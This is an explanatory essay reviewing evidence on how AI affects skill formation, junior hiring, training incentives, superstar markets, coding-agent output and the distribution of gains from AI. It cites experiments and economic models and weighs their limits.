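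Some employers help their workers use AI more than others do. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), the American public companies that adopted ChatGPT earliest were larger and more highly valued than average, and relied more on intangible assets such as software and know-how. If these firms also fit AI into their work more successfully, their lead over other firms could grow, even if AI narrowed the gaps among their own staff. In Denmark, the differences between firms were less systematic. More productive firms were slightly more likely to encourage chatbot use, but firms' recorded characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so two accountants at similar firms could get very different amounts of help with AI.

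## Do people become more capable, or only perform better while the AI is there?

Most experiments on AI at work measure *assisted performance*, which is what people can do while they have the tool. *Retained skill* is what they can do once it is gone. The two can move in opposite directions, because people build skill by practising and AI can do the work they would have practised on. AI could therefore narrow differences in what people produce while widening differences in their skill.

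The follow-up questions in Argentina and the software outages at the support centre were rough tests of retained skill, and neither showed harm. The results are less reassuring when people are trying to learn something new and the AI will give them the answer.

### When the AI supplies the answers

In the best-known study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface got 48 percent better grades on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse grades on a later exam that everyone took without it. Students who used a second version, with instructions meant to protect learning, got 127 percent better practice grades than students without AI, and most of the harm to exam grades disappeared.

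Working programmers can also learn less when they use AI. For Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone built two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

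Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | At least 65% |
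| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | At least 65% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | At least 65% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The comparison suggests that careful use can preserve learning, since people who coded by hand scored about the same as the minimum for the higher-scoring groups. Careful use needn't be slow either, since those who asked only about concepts were the second fastest group, behind those who had the AI write everything. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to affect learning more than this assistant did.

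*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. The second, which corrected a flaw in the first, gave 585 people fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, but lost access without warning before the last three problems. They solved 71 percent of those three, compared with 77 percent for people who never had GPT-5.

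Most of the harm was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent, while people without AI skipped 7 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. But pay didn't depend on correct answers, and people who had just lost the AI may not have felt like trying. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so this is better evidence of an immediate after-effect than of lost skill.

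Studies over longer periods also find that better homework doesn't guarantee more learning. In a course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that randomly assigned early access to AI raised homework scores by 2.6 points. There was no detectable difference on a midterm without AI, where the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The pupils weren't assigned to use AI, so other changes at the same time may have affected their scores.

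### When the AI teaches

AI can also raise retained skill. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own tools, including coaches that answered questions with questions, exam tutors, and simulated clients for students to interview. Randomly chosen classes started using the tools immediately, and the rest waited a term. The tools raised scores on exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, by 0.32 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.59.

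The trial was too small to show which designs worked, and the instructors knew which group they were in. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home. If so, the trial measured what a purpose-built tool adds to students' usual ways of studying, and some of the gain may come from replacing worse uses of AI.

Other AI tutors have had smaller or similar effects. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach instead of giving answers, raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as ordinary practice on the same website. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

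Students do not always learn more with AI when they have to try on their own first. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access outscored those who had to read on their own first. These students were preparing for an exam that paid for good results, so copying answers would not have helped them. Most jobs are more like the mathematics experiment, where students had problems to finish, because an employer pays for finished work and a junior employee can finish it sooner by handing it to the AI.

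Whether AI widens the skill gap depends partly on who uses it to learn. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment with 318 university students. Those who questioned the AI actively and critically scored higher than the group without AI on an exam that everyone took without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers who showed signs of letting AI do their practice for them tended to improve more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests. Those contests don't allow AI, so they admit only people who have acquired the skill themselves. Neither study shows that active use caused the better results, but both are consistent with a future in which keen learners pull ahead of everyone else.

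### How routine work pays for training

People also learn on the job, and AI can change who gets hired. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms usually solve this by having juniors earn money for them while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, and so recover the cost of training before the associate leaves.

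When AI reviews contracts, a law firm loses the income that paid for training its junior lawyers. The firm would have to pay for the training itself, and the associate could still leave. So it hires fewer juniors and plans to recruit experienced lawyers from rivals when it needs them. If every firm does this, the profession trains fewer lawyers than firms will want. Years later, fewer people will have handled enough cases to tell a good AI draft from a bad one.

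In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model the conditions under which this bargain survives. In the later version of their model, it depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

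A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces X a year and could earn that much anywhere. Training lasts T years, and the firm keeps everything the junior produces during it. A junior who knows a lot early on will leave, so the firm has to release its knowledge gradually. If people discount future income at a rate r, the junior is just willing to stay when their output t years before the end of training is X × e^(−rt). The firm's total gain, valued at the start, is

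T × X × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The junior then starts out producing X/e, or 37 percent of an expert's output. At a discount rate of 20 percent, training lasts five years.

Now suppose the expert produces 100 and AI can produce 30 alone. Juniors start at 37, already more than the AI, so nothing changes. If the AI reaches 60, the firm has to teach juniors up to that level before they are worth employing. It then has less knowledge left to exchange for cheap work, and training shrinks to about two and a half years. If the AI reaches 90, training shrinks to about six months, and a firm with any fixed cost of taking on juniors may not hire any.

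AI can also make experts more productive. If AI raised the expert's output to 200 but could still produce only 60 on its own, the ratio would be 3.3 and training would be safe. Training is at risk when AI gets close to what experts can do without also multiplying their output. The same kind of AI lets a beginner perform almost as well as an expert today.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it had advertised a job dedicated to integrating generative AI, which 3.7 percent of firms had done. Junior employment at adopting firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023, and the relative decline reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment stayed on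 its earlier trend. Adopting firms hired fewer juniors but didn't make more of them leave, and tasks that AI can do appeared less often in their adverts for junior jobs.

The fall in junior employment began only months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, in which case the fall could reverse if those expectations were wrong. These firms are unusually large and could also have been reacting to something else. But when the researchers lined firms up by the date of their first such advert, junior employment started falling about two quarters afterwards, with no sign of a decline before it. That timing is harder to explain by a shock that hit every firm at once.

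*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The cause was again reduced hiring, and older workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, and didn't fall where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

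The result weakens when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen account for education. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Something else about occupations with many graduates might explain the decline, or AI might affect those occupations more because it is good at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

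The Danish data give the strongest reason to doubt that AI is replacing junior workers. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young people in exposed occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than elsewhere, even where they supplied the tools and training. If AI was replacing juniors, these workplaces should have been among the first to hire fewer. However, encouraging people to use a chatbot may change much less than employing someone to build AI into the firm's work. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before most firms had agents.

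Results from other countries are mixed:

- In Australia, DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the federal employment department, found that employment of people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than that of older people since ChatGPT appeared. Across all ages, occupations with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 percent less employment than their earlier trend implied, but this effect lost statistical significance under two other measures of exposure.
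- In Norway, Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, found that private-sector employment had grown 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed. These figures cover workers of all ages, so they could hide a fall among the young.
- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms.

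Even in the United States, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in young graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This is consistent with the payroll results if young people who would have gone into jobs exposed to AI are finding other work, but they would still miss the training those jobs used to provide.

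### What else could explain the decline

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs people can do from home, and firms may prefer experienced staff when nobody is in the office to teach a beginner. DEWR cites a study by Lambert and Schindler that found remote work could account for the American decline. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026. But in the payroll data, adjusting for remote work only reduces the fall from 18 points to 15.

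Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring could also have hit the same occupations. They fit the timing of the first declines better than the later ones, since the gap in the payroll data kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. A general hiring slowdown hurts people looking for a first job more than those who already have one, but it doesn't by itself explain why jobs exposed to AI would be hit hardest.

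AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, but nobody has established how much. The evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring in other countries is much weaker.

### Can beginners start on harder work?

If AI does the routine work, juniors might move on to interesting problems in their first year instead of their fifth. There is some evidence that AI helps people move into new jobs. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But few users switched, and they most often moved into IT support and office work, which don't require formal credentials.

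Firms don't yet seem to be giving juniors harder work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks typical of senior jobs had not measurably moved into adverts for junior jobs. Juniors may also struggle with such work when they get it. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied ten junior and ten senior software engineers. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied too much on AI agents or had little intuition for correcting their mistakes, while seniors used AI for ideas and small pieces of the job. Juniors liked asking AI basic questions but still depended on colleagues for deeper understanding.

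Cheap AI tutoring could also solve the problem of recovering training costs, since firms would have little to recover. But somebody has to give juniors time to learn and check what they can do without help, as the university instructors did. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, most of whom agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills for more advanced work. Experienced workers were also training hard with AI, so better teaching may not help beginners catch up.

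Today's narrowing could therefore lead to fewer experts later. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year and 300 of them become experts within ten years. A lasting 9 percent cut in hiring would reduce that to 273. If a third of those hired also used AI instead of practicing and never became experts, it would fall to 182. The loss from reduced hiring could be smaller if firms mainly turn away people who would have left anyway. The loss from missed practice is only a guess, because no experiment has followed junior workers for years.

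No data can yet show whether AI is keeping juniors from becoming experts, because people who started work in 2023 have had less than four years to become one. Having fewer experts would also matter less if AI came to need less direction and checking. People with domain expertise succeed more often with coding agents, which suggests that AI still benefits from both. The risk is greatest in jobs where AI does most of what juniors used to do and employers judge juniors only on work they produce with it.

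## When do small differences in talent bring very large rewards?

A plumber who is slightly better than the others in town may charge a little more, but can fix only one sink at a time, so the others still get plenty of work. A singer who is slightly better than the rest can sell recordings to the whole world and earn many times what they do. Economists call markets like the singer's *superstar markets*. If AI lets one person serve far more customers in other kinds of work too, a small lead in ability could bring a very large lead in pay, even if AI has also narrowed the gap in ability.

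The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the theory in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. Clement (2002) explains in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* that the theory rests on two conditions. First, buyers would rather have one excellent product than several mediocre ones. In Rosen's words, "a succession of mediocre singers does not add up to a single outstanding performance". Second, one producer can serve a huge number of buyers at little extra cost. Before the phonograph, the best singer in town might be the best anyone there ever heard. Afterwards, people everywhere could listen to Enrico Caruso, and the local star had to compete with him.

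Both conditions are necessary. Nobody would pay much extra for the best product if buyers were happy with two cheap ones instead. And if the best producer could serve only a few people, everyone else would have to go to the second best.

Pay seems to vary more in jobs with a wide reach. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses US government data to compare pay within occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4. These figures leave out the very highest earners, where the difference between the two jobs is probably larger.

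### A market with two sellers

Suppose two people sell competing products, and each buyer wants only one. Buyers value the better product at $100 and the other at $95. There are 2,000 buyers, and each seller can serve 1,000. Neither seller has room for the other's customers, so each can charge the full value, and they can earn up to $100,000 and $95,000. The better product's seller earns about 5 percent more, in proportion to the difference in quality.

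Now suppose that either seller can serve a market of 200,000 buyers at no extra cost. The weaker seller will cut the price towards zero to win customers. The better seller's product is worth $5 more, so that seller can still charge $5, get every buyer and earn $1,000,000, while the weaker seller earns nothing.

The last two rows of the table add AI. In the first of these, AI raises the weaker product's value to $99, and in the second it also extends each seller's reach to 2,000,000 buyers.

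| | Buyers | Value of the two products | Better seller earns | Other seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can serve only 1,000 | 2,000 | $100 and $95 | up to $100,000 | up to $95,000 |
| Either can serve everyone | 200,000 | $100 and $95 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI improves the weaker product | 200,000 | $100 and $99 | $200,000 | $0 |
| AI also extends reach | 2,000,000 | $100 and $99 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

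When sellers can serve any number of buyers, the winner's income is the lead in quality multiplied by the number of buyers. AI reduces the lead if it helps weaker performers most, and it increases the number of buyers if it lets sellers reach more people. In the example, the first effect cuts the lead to a fifth, so the winner earns more than before only if the market grows more than fivefold. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger. In either case the weaker seller earns nothing, even with a product that is now almost as good, so the pay gap can be very large when the output gap is small.

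Buyers do very well, since they pay $5 for something worth $100, but most sellers do badly. If the 200,000 buyers had previously lived in 100 separate towns like the first one, 200 sellers would have earned up to $19.5 million between them, whereas now one seller earns $1 million.

Real markets are rarely this extreme, because some people will prefer the product that most buyers think is worse. Sellers also don't always compete on price. Epoch AI assumes that Spotify pays every artist about $0.004 per stream, and estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from the service in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned $5–25 million. In a market like that, the star earns more by getting a larger share of the listening, so a rival who became almost as good wouldn't force the star to cut prices.

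AI's early effects on pay may also differ from its later ones. Clement describes a model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which cheaper copying at first raises pay for all performers, because it lets them all reach new customers. Only later do the best performers crowd out the least efficient. If AI follows this course, rising incomes among ordinary producers in the first few years wouldn't show that the gains will last.

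### How far can one person's work reach?

Copying a finished song or app has cost almost nothing for decades, so AI adds little to the reach of a product that already exists. But AI agents could let one person make something that used to need a team. They could also help people whose work can't be copied serve more customers. A tax adviser, for example, has to give each client different advice. If agents did the calculations and drafting, the best adviser in a city could take on clients who now go to the tenth best.

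How many more clients an adviser can take on depends on how long the adviser takes to check the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that one person will be able to operate at the scale of a traditional start-up, and that the limit will be people's capacity to verify what agents produce. They contrast the cost of getting a machine to do a task, which keeps falling as computing power grows, with the cost of checking the result, which depends on human time and doesn't fall in the same way.

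Say the adviser works 40 hours a week and used to spend 10 hours on each client, enough for four clients a week. If agents do everything except one hour of checking per client, the adviser can serve 40. Making the agents ten times faster wouldn't raise that number, because each client would still need an hour of the adviser's attention. The adviser could serve more only by checking less. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do that, because the firm gets the extra revenue at once, while the errors may surface much later or harm someone else.

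Their theory fits the early history of generative AI, which first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can judge in seconds. But it is still a theory and doesn't show how much any real person's reach has grown.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, look at a different limit, which is how well people and agents work together. Their model separates *competence*, or skill at tasks, from *coordination*, or skill at working with others. In their main numerical example, the team size that gets the most output per member is

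1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the team's average level of coordination. At a level of 0.75 the best size is 6, and at 0.95 it is 34. As c approaches 1 the best size grows without limit. Competence doesn't appear in the formula at all, so agents that become brilliant at individual tasks make a team of a given size more productive without making a larger team worthwhile.

Current agents still coordinate rather poorly. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. By that estimate, a person with 100 agents gets somewhere between 9 and 23 times the output of one agent. (The estimate ignores speed, which is often the main reason to use many agents, so it probably understates their value.)

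A person who is good at directing others has an advantage for as long as AI lacks that skill. In the model, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 before AI arrives, in units where running one copy of an AI agent costs 1. When AI surpasses everyone at every task but coordinates no better than before, coordinators earn 0.48 and specialists 0.39, so coordinators are now ahead but both groups are much worse off. If AI becomes good enough at coordination that bigger teams are always better, one giant AI firm supplies the largest markets and some human coordinators lose their jobs.

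Imas and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Still, in their model directing agents pays relatively well for a while and then may not, so I don't see how the model supports the popular picture in which people who direct agents simply become the new superstars.

### The people who build AI

AI researchers come close to meeting both of Rosen's conditions. Epoch AI roughly estimates that their annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at the leading companies, who earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

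An AI researcher's work can reach almost a billion people, because that many use ChatGPT and the same few models serve all of them. A researcher whose ideas made a product worth 3 cents a year more to each of a billion users would add $30 million a year in value. Companies also can't easily replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because computing power limits how many large experiments they can run. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten. An excellent researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring another very good researcher doesn't help much if they would learn from the same two experiments.

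On this account, someone who earns a hundred times as much as a colleague may be only slightly better at research. But Epoch AI also lists other reasons for the high pay. Companies that believe they are racing for a huge prize may pay almost anything for a small advantage, and Meta reportedly offered packages worth $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Nobody has a good measure of a researcher's quality, so we can't tell how much of the pay comes from each cause. The pay figures for top researchers come from news reports.

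The case is also only loosely related to AI augmentation. These researchers are highly paid mainly because so many people use what they build, and this would be true even if they never used AI. Epoch AI expects the pay gap to grow as research turns into managing many agents, but it has no data on whether agents help the best researchers more than the rest.

### Where the extra code goes

If agents let individuals do the work of a team, finished products should multiply along with code. The GitHub data that Demirer and colleagues collected are the best test so far. They add up the effects of three generations of tools: software that completes code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together these raised commits by about 180 percent, the number of projects a developer contributed to by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. (The last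 figure covers only the first two generations, because agents that work alone can't publish a release.)

The gain shrinks because software passes through several stages, and people still do much of the work at each one. Demirer and colleagues estimate that human effort and the work arriving from the previous stage are poor substitutes. Having three times as much code to review doesn't help much if the reviewer has the same number of hours. With their estimates, the formula for each stage is

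G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where A is how many times more work arrives from the stage before, and G is how many times more comes out. Code completion raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A starts at 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 for the next stage, an increase of 54 percent, and that becomes the A for the stage after it.

| Stage | Measured increase with code completion | Increase from the formula |
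|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the two numbers in the formula to match these same measurements, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. But the formula shows how severe a human bottleneck can be. If AI made writing code infinitely fast and changed nothing else, the formula would still give only about 9 percent more releases.

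Agents did better than this because they also help with the later stages, for example by preparing whole pull requests for review. The bottleneck moves as the tools improve. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The data end in early 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since, so the gain in releases could well be larger now.

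People may also start using an agent just when they begin an ambitious project, which would exaggerate the agent's measured effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. One showed no lasting effect on commits, and the other, which may itself be useful, showed a 23 percent increase. Agents that work alongside the developer showed a 109 percent increase, so timing probably explains only a small part of that increase.

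Agents seem to have modestly extended the typical developer's reach. But the superstar theory is about the best producers, and people with more domain expertise succeed more often with coding agents. Even if the average increase is 30 percent, a few people could now be releasing several times as much as before.

### More apps for the same audience

Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in several online stores to see whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google's Android store, the number fell for a long time to about 42,000 a month, then rose modestly to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions increased from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026.

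Total use of new apps, measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's releases received in their first three months, was flat or falling in all three stores. New apps were also more likely to have almost no audience. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

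Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly aren't reaching people. That seems right on average, but the number of successful apps may still have risen. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent. If the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings went up.

The new apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but impossible to find. The data fit both explanations. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models the second by assuming that people have a fixed amount of attention. Suppose users will spend a total of 1 million hours on new apps, each hour earns the maker $1, and an app costs $10,000 to build. Makers keep entering until they only break even, which happens at 100 apps. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, they break even at 1,000 apps, each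 with a tenth as many hours of use. More people get to build something, but the average maker still makes no profit.

Catovic then assumes that a product's popularity helps it attract more users, as happens when stores recommend whatever is already selling. In one version, a product with 10,000 users is 100 times as likely to attract the next user as an equally good product with 100 users. A new product can match an established one in quality and still attract almost no users.

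This theory differs from Rosen's, in which the star actually is slightly better. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, notes that economists disagree about how success relates to talent. If stars succeed because their work is better, AI tools that improve everyone else's work will erode their lead. If they succeed because they are already popular, such tools may bring them more competitors without threatening them much.

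There is plenty of evidence that app markets are concentrated. Catovic cites figures showing that the top 1 percent of publishers that earn money take about 94 percent of revenue on the American App Store. The same source cites an average of about 30 apps used per smartphone owner each month, a number that has barely changed in years. But a snapshot can't show that AI made the market more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues measured total use and the share of apps with tiny audiences, not the share going to the most successful apps. So far the evidence better supports the claim that newcomers face many competitors than the claim that the most successful apps are increasing their lead.

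Other markets have responded differently. Demirer and colleagues cite research on a stock image marketplace where large numbers of AI-made pictures crowded out established sellers. Buyers probably care little about who made the images, so an established name offers sellers little protection. They also cite a study of Amazon, where new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, but the many books with small readerships together still benefited readers. In music, *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) reports that over a third of the tracks uploaded each day to one big streaming service are made entirely by AI, and that listeners mostly can't tell them apart from music by people. However, the upload figure doesn't measure how often these tracks are played, and tracks that nobody finds take nothing from established musicians.

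Attention is also less scarce for software that doesn't need a mass audience. A nurse who builds a scheduling tool for one hospital ward already knows all its users. Demirer and colleagues couldn't see software that companies build for themselves or for other businesses. Agents may be producing more value there than one would infer from the app stores.

### How good is the evidence for one-person companies?

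Catovic quotes a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that there will be "billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI". The forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and individual success stories would be weak evidence for it. Some founders in any large group will succeed alone, so one would also need to know how many tried and failed.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) theorises that a small team directing a network of specialised agents could earn as much revenue as a large company without the cost of a large staff. Such a firm would also pay its people more, because losing a key engineer would be catastrophic for a team of ten but not for one of 10,000. As evidence, the paper cites a decline since the 1980s in the extra pay that large firms offer. That decline began decades before AI agents existed, so it is weak evidence of their effects.

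Data on actual start-ups point to a much smaller change. Imas and colleagues cite research by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, who found that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than others founded at the same time, or six people instead of eight. This doesn't show that the smaller companies sell as much, or that AI caused them to be smaller.

The most detailed evidence about a single person comes from Itaú Unibanco, a bank in Brazil. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project there to build a digital signature service for people without an account. The bank had planned for four people to work on it for 18 weeks. In August and September 2025, one engineer built it in nine weeks with four AI agents, which handled requirements, specifications and two kinds of coding. The engineer accepted 90 percent of the AI's code without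 major changes, and testers found one defect before release. The project took an eighth of the planned labour, which matches the reported saving of more than 85 percent in direct staffing cost.

The project had no control group, so the comparison is with a plan, and plans are often wrong. Three of the five authors work for the bank. The bank's productivity measure relies on an AI system to score the complexity of each piece of work, and that system tends to give higher scores to the kind of work that came late in the project. We also can't tell from one success how often the same arrangement would fail.

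The engineer also had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's own systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues think this experience was essential, because undocumented features of older software caused much of the rework and the engineer had to catch mistakes that teammates would otherwise have caught. If they are right, the agents multiplied the output of someone who already knew the job, and a newcomer with the same four agents would probably have struggled.

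The engineer also relied on other people. An accessibility specialist approved each feature, and a human reviewer tested the product before release. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to delivery, even as the engineer's output rose, because it had to wait for these approvals. The bank also supplied the older systems, the legal compliance and a brand with more than 100 million customers. An engineer who left to start a one-person company could take the agents along but would have to find these other things elsewhere.

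## If AI levels skills, who gets the money?

Once AI makes many people equally good at a job, their earnings depend less on how well they work and more on how many others can do the same work and who owns what they all need to do it.

If AI lets a lawyer who sells contracts for $200 each draft ten a day instead of five, a day's work is worth $1,000 more at the old price. The table shows four places that money could go.

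| What happens | Lawyer's daily income | Who gets the extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays at $200 and AI costs nothing | $2,000 | The lawyer |
| Other lawyers also double their output, and the price falls to $100 | $1,000 | Customers |
| The lawyer works for a firm on a fixed salary | $1,000 | The employer |
| The only supplier of the AI charges $1,000 a day | $1,000 | The AI supplier |

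The first outcome won't last if every lawyer can buy the same software, because some will cut their prices to fill the hours it frees up. If halving the price doubles the number of contracts people want, every lawyer keeps a job at the old income. If demand grows less, some lawyers have to find other work.

Levelling also removes the reward for being better than others. Suppose the best lawyer in town used to charge $300, $100 more than other lawyers, because her drafts were more reliable. Once everyone's drafts are that reliable, no customer needs to pay the extra $100. The pay gap narrows, but only because the best lawyer earns less.

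### Easy tasks and hard tasks

How software affects pay depends partly on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one worker must be able to do. When software takes over the hardest tasks, people who couldn't do them can still do the rest, so more people enter the job and pay falls. When it takes over the easy tasks, mostly hard ones remain, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

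Their two main examples are accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers took over after 1980. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, the easy part of their job, and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

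| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two jobs could fit the theory by luck, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303 American occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone, and rated each task's expertise by how much its description used rare, field-specific words. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to gain workers and fall behind in pay, while those that lost inexpert tasks tended to do the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have shrunk for another reason, since firms need only so much bookkeeping and fewer clerks can do it if each works faster.

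Thompson gave MIT Sloan a more recent example. Taxi drivers once needed to know a city's streets, but satellite navigation made that knowledge common, so there are now many more drivers and they earn less. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. In the experiments where novices catch up with experts, software seems to take over the hard part of the job, so this theory would predict that such jobs become easier to enter and pay less.

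But some workers can gain even when average pay in a job falls. A warehouse worker on $11 an hour who became an inventory clerk at $12.43 got a raise, while a clerk who used to earn $14.30 took a cut. Pay across the economy could become more equal if enough people move up this way.

### The optimistic case

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how much people would gain by moving up. In its model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), choose an occupation and learn on the job. AI can speed up a task, take it over completely or *simplify* it, meaning that the task requires less skill.

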